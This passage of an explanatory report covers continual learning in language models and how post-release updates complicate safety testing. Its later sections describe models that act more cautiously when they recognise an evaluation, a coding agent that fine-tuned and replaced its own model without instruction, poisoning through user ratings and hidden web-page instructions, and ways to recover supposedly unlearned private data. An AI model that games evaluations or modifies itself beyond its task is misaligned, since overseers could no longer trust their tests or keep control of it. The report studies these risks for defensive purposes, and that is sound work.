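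The three unrelated tasks came in a single order. The paper mentions averages over other orders, but its appendix doesn't include them. A different order might change which method appears to forget most. The comparison also didn't include a combined method such as *On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization*, which alternates between improving the prompt and the weights.

The size of the model may matter even more. Like SDFT, GEPA depends on how well a model learns from text in its context, and larger models are better at that. In tests of stronger models, keeping the earlier work in the context is hard to beat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with plain in-context learning are the top two systems on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which covers 301 tasks in six sequences. Running Sonnet inside Claude Code gave slightly worse results and cost more.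 But methods that change weights have not yet been tested on this benchmark.

Learning from experience remains difficult even when the text is in the context window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels of increasing scope, written by more than 50 experts. Across 17 combinations of leading models and agent software, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. The best system completed 47.7% of the levels, and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

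### ImprintBench: using what the model has learned

A model can answer a direct question about a new fact and still ignore it when it matters. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduces ImprintBench to test for this. A program generates fresh questions from news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. The questions fall into six families, shown here with examples from the developer's project:

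| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Which port does Redis use? |
| Temporal update | Which port does it use now that the team has moved it? |
| Referential resolution | What is the address of "the server we set up for rate limiting"? |
| Combining facts | Would a firewall that allows ports 6000 to 6379 let the connection through? |
| Implicit relevance | Choose a free port for a new service on build-2 |
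| Boundary awareness | Which port does a database use that nobody has mentioned? |

Retrieval and training both failed in systematic ways, so neither route to continual learning covers all six. Other experiments suggest where each has trouble.

Retrieval is clearly weak when relevance is implicit, because a request for a free port on build-2 may not resemble the note about Redis. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes a benchmark for this problem, in which the stored fact about a user has no words similar to those in the question. Public sources such as allergen guidance and travel rules link the fact to the question. Each task also has control questions that help distinguish a missed connection from other causes of a wrong answer.

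A model doesn't have to look up knowledge stored in its weights, and with enough practice it can use that knowledge unprompted. Shenfeld and colleagues asked indirect questions about the 2025 disasters, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. Models trained with SDFT answered 98% correctly, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 7% for training on the articles alone. *Believe It or Not* (2025) similarly found that facts taught through synthetic documents influenced a model's behaviour in loosely related tasks. Facts in the prompt also had this effect, but directly editing specific weights did not work well.

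Training on raw text is much less reliable. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), every method of continued training on new texts trailed a system that always retrieved the right passage by about 30%. The models remembered the causes and effects of events better than places and people, which suggests they would also have trouble with port numbers. Training also does poorly on boundary awareness, at least when the model hasn't practiced saying no, as Deng's adapters showed.

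When the whole conversation is in the context, the model doesn't have to search for a fact, but it must still act on it. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested whether 17 models adjusted their behaviour to earlier experience without being reminded, and none scored above 66% overall. They picked up preferences 75.0% of the time but learned not to do something only 17.6% of the time. By that measure, the assistant would adopt snake_case more readily than it would stop trying a fix that had already failed.

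Updating a belief is also harder than filling a gap, and the developer's port has to replace the standard one. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) tests the two cases separately and, for contradicted beliefs, checks whether the old answer comes back. But the old answer may still be needed, for example to interpret a log file from before the move. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) therefore includes 111 questions about the past alongside those about the present.

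The table matches four kinds of change to the methods with the best results so far, in the July comparison or elsewhere.

| Kind of change | The developer's case | What did best | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Names in snake_case | Text that is always in the context, or an adapter trained on many dialogues | Fair: 91% and 94% in the test by Dennis and colleagues, but the July comparison left preferences out |
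| Single fact | Redis moves to another port | A corrected note or prompt; in the weights, SDFT with plenty of practice questions | Good for SDFT on new facts, at 89%; weak for replacing old ones, where gains came to a few questions in 50 |
| Slow drift | The team's habits change over the years | SDFT, then Cartridges | Weak: SDFT's lead rests on as few as 50 predictions |
| New skill | Finding out why tests fail | A playbook or GEPA when examples are few; GRPO or the original SDPO when many attempts can be scored; SDFT to protect older skills | Fair for each method alone, but no fair test of all of them together |

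## Testing and protecting a model that changes after release

The developer can check whether an assistant has learned the new Redis port by asking for it. It is harder to tell whether the same night of training made it more likely to write malware, because nobody would expect training on Redis to have that effect. Providers share one fixed set of weights mainly because batching makes sharing cheap, but a fixed model is also easier to test, and it can't pass one customer's secrets to another.

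### A safety test describes one set of weights

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government institute today receives a model from a company, tests it and writes a report, and the company then releases the same weights. The report remains valid until the next version. If the model learns from its users, its weights change after release, and the report soon describes weights that are no longer in use.

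The Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from use for six months. Its behaviour changes in three ways, none of which requires an attack. It learns about exploits from security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns to give in when users object to a refusal, because most of those users are annoyed programmers with a legitimate task. It may even learn to recognise the style of a formal evaluation and behave more cautiously during one.

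Today's products change more after release than the argument suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a defence may weaken when new documents enter a retrieval index. So an assistant with frozen weights and a growing file of notes is also no longer quite the system the institute tested.

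### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Experiments support the Initiative's worry about refusals, even when the training data contain no arguments about refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models, including Qwen3-8B, on only harmless data to make 138 versions, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. The adapters had rank 16 and changed only the attention matrices, like the 31 MB personal adapter considered earlier, and they were trained for only 200 steps.

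| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.1% |
| Adapter trained on school mathematics or medical exam questions | 1.4–3.8% |
| Adapter trained on general or coding instructions | 23.3–33.7% |
| All weights trained on general or coding instructions | 40.6–70.8% |

A likely reason is that instruction data contain varied requests, and the assistant always carries them out. The developer's conversations are similar, and so are the practice dialogues of Dennis and colleagues, who trained for about 18,000 steps and didn't test refusals.

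Training on data that look safe may still make a model less safe. In Cao's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after adapter training on the same problems. The paper's own fine-tuning method preserved safety much better, with competitive mathematics scores. Cao and colleagues also found that repeating a run with a different random seed changed the compliance rate by as much as 26 points, so a provider can't test one adapter and assume that the others are safe.

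The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the components that learn from stable components, which would hold the safety behaviour. An adapter on a frozen base model already does this literally, and the table shows that it isn't enough. Although the original weights stay the same, the adapter changes the results of calculations that use them.

Its suggestion to monitor the mechanisms behind refusals inside the model looks more promising. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a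 median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

This second reading could serve as an early warning. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation had typically halved after 25 steps and was already close to its final level. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A provider could take the reading during training and stop if the separation falls sharply, but an outside tester would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

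### Testing every version

Cursor runs regression tests before each release, and a provider of personal adapters could do something similar every day. Writing 288 answers of up to 128 tokens takes about 37,000 tokens. At the 4 cents per million tokens estimated earlier for Qwen3-8B with adapters, testing a million adapters would cost about $1,500 a day, plus the cost of a model to judge the answers. Training them would cost $5 million at $5 each. Goedecke's *What's so hard about continuous learning?* argues that letting many customers train their own models makes it basically impossible to keep them safe. This is too pessimistic about automatic tests, but it is right about review by human experts, who can't examine a million models.

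*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much behaviour changes from version t to version t + 1:

drift = share of test requests x for which gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)

Here g(x) is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should inspect. It also misses changes in content. If the assistant used to give port 6380 and now gives 6379, the drift is zero because it answered both times.

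Tests on small samples can miss real changes. If a model fails none of 288 test requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore measures how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed and, when it finds no change, reports how large a change it could have missed. Missed changes can add up, so a provider also has to compare each version with the original. If each release raised harmful compliance by 0.1 percentage points, no comparison with the previous version would show it, but with a release every five hours, the total increase would reach 14 points in a month.

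The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if continuous tests become part of what a model learns from, the model may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. Keeping test conversations out of the training data is an obvious precaution, but it wouldn't stop a model from recognising the style of a test.

A more fundamental limit is that tests can't predict what the next update will do. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can answer every possible request identically and still behave very differently after one gradient step. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output for an input x is a × b × x. Training takes one step, with a learning rate of 0.01, on an example where x = 1 and the output should be lower. For simplicity, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 1.

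| | a, b before | Output before | a, b after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model 2 | 10, 0.1 | 1 | 9.999, 0 | 0 |

Nobody could have told the two models apart by asking them questions before the training step. The proof uses a matrix and its inverse in place of 10 and 0.1. Bakman and colleagues also trained language models that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful requests after one training step on unrelated, harmless data.

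Those models were built deliberately, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces similar ones. Retesting after the update would reveal the change if the tests covered it. Cursor can retest before each release, and a provider can retest nightly adapters. Test-time training leaves no time for this because the weights change in the middle of a conversation.

When a test fails, the company needs to be able to restore an earlier version. Storing the versions is feasible, since saving a model as large as Kimi K2.5 every five hours for a month would take up about 86 terabytes. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o, even though it knew which update to undo. With 144 versions a month, a company would need a log of what each update learned to know which one to undo, and the Initiative also proposes such a log. The company also has to control who or what can start an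 update. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the security company Irregular, describes experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance job fine-tuned and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to.

A model that is never updated isn't safe either, because people keep finding new ways to attack it. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, announced a mathematical proof in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST says the proof supports an approach to security based on continuous monitoring and updating.

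### In-Cell Learning keeps the released file unchanged

Test reports and approvals usually refer to one exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach a model new facts while keeping that file bit-for-bit identical.

The method relies on quantisation, which shrinks a model by rounding its weights. In a common 4-bit format, the file stores one of 16 codes for each weight and a scale for each block of 64 weights, which together give the rounded value. Suppose neighbouring codes in one block stand for 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.275 rounds to 0.20, and this interval is called the code's cell. The file doesn't show where in the cell the original weight was, so it could have been 0.17 or 0.26.

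Training can use the interval that rounding left free. The distance from 0.20 to the nearer wall of its cell is 0.05. After subtracting a safety margin of 1% of the cell's width, the weight has 0.04875 of room in either direction. The training program learns two small matrices, as LoRA does, and computes

weight in use = stored weight + room × tanh(s × entry of BA)

Here s is a fixed number, usually 40. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave its cell however much training changes A and B. If the entry of BA is 0.01, the weight in use is 0.20 + 0.04875 × tanh(0.4), or about 0.2185. The model calculates with 0.2185, but rounding it again gives the stored code for 0.20. The matrices are stored in a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

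Liu and colleagues prove that any weights inside the cells round back to the released codes if the checker uses the scales from the released file and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. When the researchers filled the cells of a smaller model at random and let a standard program compute new scales, 42.4% of the codes changed. In their first series of updates to an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model, rounding in storage moved 19,791 weights out of their cells. After they froze 272,192 of the model's 6.9 billion quantised weights, all the quantised weights kept their codes through six updates in a row. In two series with a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its cell.

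The updates do teach the model something. The eight-billion-weight model recalled about 96% of a collection of real facts after a single update. But an unchanged file doesn't mean unchanged behaviour, as the scores of the same model show:

| Test | Released 4-bit model | With an update |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 78.4% | 82.7% |
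| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.0% | 70.9% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 71.0% | 68.7% |

These are single runs, and the researchers can't explain the improvements. They conclude from the differences that anyone who relies on the model has to repeat the behavioural tests with the update switched on, because a harmful update can pass the check on the file as easily as a useful one. The file only provides a fixed reference to compare with and return to.

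An ordinary adapter provides that too, as long as nobody merges it into the base model. In-Cell Learning also limits how far each weight can move, which seems to help. When Liu and colleagues made ordinary adapters fit these limits, the models' predictions on unrelated text improved in all 16 runs they could compare, excluding those whose training had failed. This is a version of the drift bounds that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks for, but it limits the weights, and many small weight changes can still add up to a large change in behaviour. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) restricts updates so that the model still meets chosen constraints with a guaranteed probability, but someone has to specify the right constraints in advance.

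The room inside the cells also runs out. In one series with a 1.7-billion-weight model, the first update taught about 255 of 500 invented facts, and each update left about 82.5% of the room that remained. If learning shrinks in proportion, even an endless series of updates would teach no more than

255 ÷ (1 − 0.825) ≈ 1,460 facts

The developer would produce that many facts in about three working weeks at the rate Dennis and colleagues extracted them from conversations. The provider can then round the updated weights into a new file, which restores the room. In the main experiments, this rounding changed between 1% and 35% of the codes and lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.8 points. The new file is a new release, so the old approvals don't apply to it.

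Liu and colleagues leave open whether a provider can renew the file indefinitely and whether the method can teach skills as well as facts. They tested repeated cycles of at most six updates. Their research software takes twice as long as the base model to answer.

### One customer's secrets in another customer's answers

When a model's weights are frozen, an attacker who wants to steal data through an assistant usually needs three things in the same context window: the secret, a hostile text that the assistant obeys, and a way to send data out. If all customers share weights that learn from conversations, a rival may be able to get the secret just by asking, because the model can learn it from one firm's conversations and repeat it in an answer to another firm.

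The developer's port is fairly safe, because only one person mentions it. A company's plan for an unannounced product is more exposed, since hundreds of employees may discuss it in different words, and varied wording makes a fact easier to retrieve from the weights. The risk is greater with next-token training on transcripts than with Cursor's rewards, because next-token training directly teaches the model what the transcripts contain.

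A provider can filter out passwords and addresses because they have a recognisable form, but a discussion of a product plan looks like any other conversation. Even if each firm has its own adapters, an adapter shared by a team could reveal to one colleague what another told the assistant in confidence.

### Hostile users and poisoned updates

A model that learns from all its users also learns from those who want to do harm. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and rate the answers. By rating wrong answers highly, the attacker could make a model state false facts, invent financial news or write insecure code after the next round of training on feedback. A few hundred interactions were enough for a model with seven billion weights. The attack hardly affected general benchmark scores, so a provider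 that checked only those would miss it.

In the main experiments, hostile examples made up a tenth of the 2,000 used for training, a far larger share than one person would have among millions of users. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves for its own training method that the number of ratings an attacker must control grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, an attacker would need ten times as many ratings, but only a tenth of the previous share. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that for some kinds of poisoning the number of bad examples matters more than their share, in which case a large user base offers less protection.

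If every user has a personal adapter, hostile ratings affect only the attacker's own assistant. To corrupt the developer's adapter, an attacker would have to get text into the developer's conversations, for example through a web page the assistant reads, and the overnight training would have to pick it up. The damage would then be limited to one person, and discarding the adapter would undo it. But a page that many assistants read could corrupt many adapters, and each owner would see only one odd case.

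Goedecke points out that an attack on weights can also have a delayed effect. A hidden instruction in a web page works only if the assistant that reads it has access to something valuable at that moment. A model that has learned bad behaviour from the page might act on it months later, when someone lets it make payments. Restoring last week's weights wouldn't help if the model had learned the behaviour a month earlier.

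Stored notes carry a similar risk, even when the model isn't trained on them. If an assistant copies a hostile instruction from a web page into its notes, the software may load that instruction into every later session. The developer can at least find the line in the file and delete it.

### Deleting what a model has learned

Suppose a colleague's phone number came up in one of the developer's conversations, and the colleague wants it removed. If the provider stores the conversations as text, it has to find and delete every copy, including saved KV caches. If it trained a personal adapter, it must also delete the practice dialogues and retrain the adapter, which costs about $5. Removing an In-Cell update works the same way, unless the provider has already rounded it into a new file.

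The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) interpret this right as applying to machine-learning systems and show how hard it is to erase such data from shared weights.

Researchers trained a model to memorise invented details of 400 people, such as postcodes and social insurance numbers, then tried five unlearning methods, which train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers. After one of them, the model typically replied to questions about the deleted postcodes with nonsense. But when the researchers considered only letters and digits, and picked the least likely one at each position, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. The unlearning had made the correct characters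 the least likely ones, which were as easy to identify as the most likely ones. Other methods had similar weaknesses.

This test requires the model's full list of probabilities, which customers of a commercial service normally can't see. Unlearning may therefore stop an assistant from telling other customers the phone number, but the provider can't honestly say that the number is gone. The number may also resurface if the model keeps learning. Bakman and colleagues note that earlier research found that further training on related text can bring back what a model had unlearned.

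The dependable way to remove a conversation from a model's weights is to return to a version from before the conversation and repeat all later training without it. If the deletion request arrives a month later and the company releases a version every five hours, it would have to repeat 144 updates. Most of the data for those updates would come from conversations with versions that had learned from the deleted conversation.
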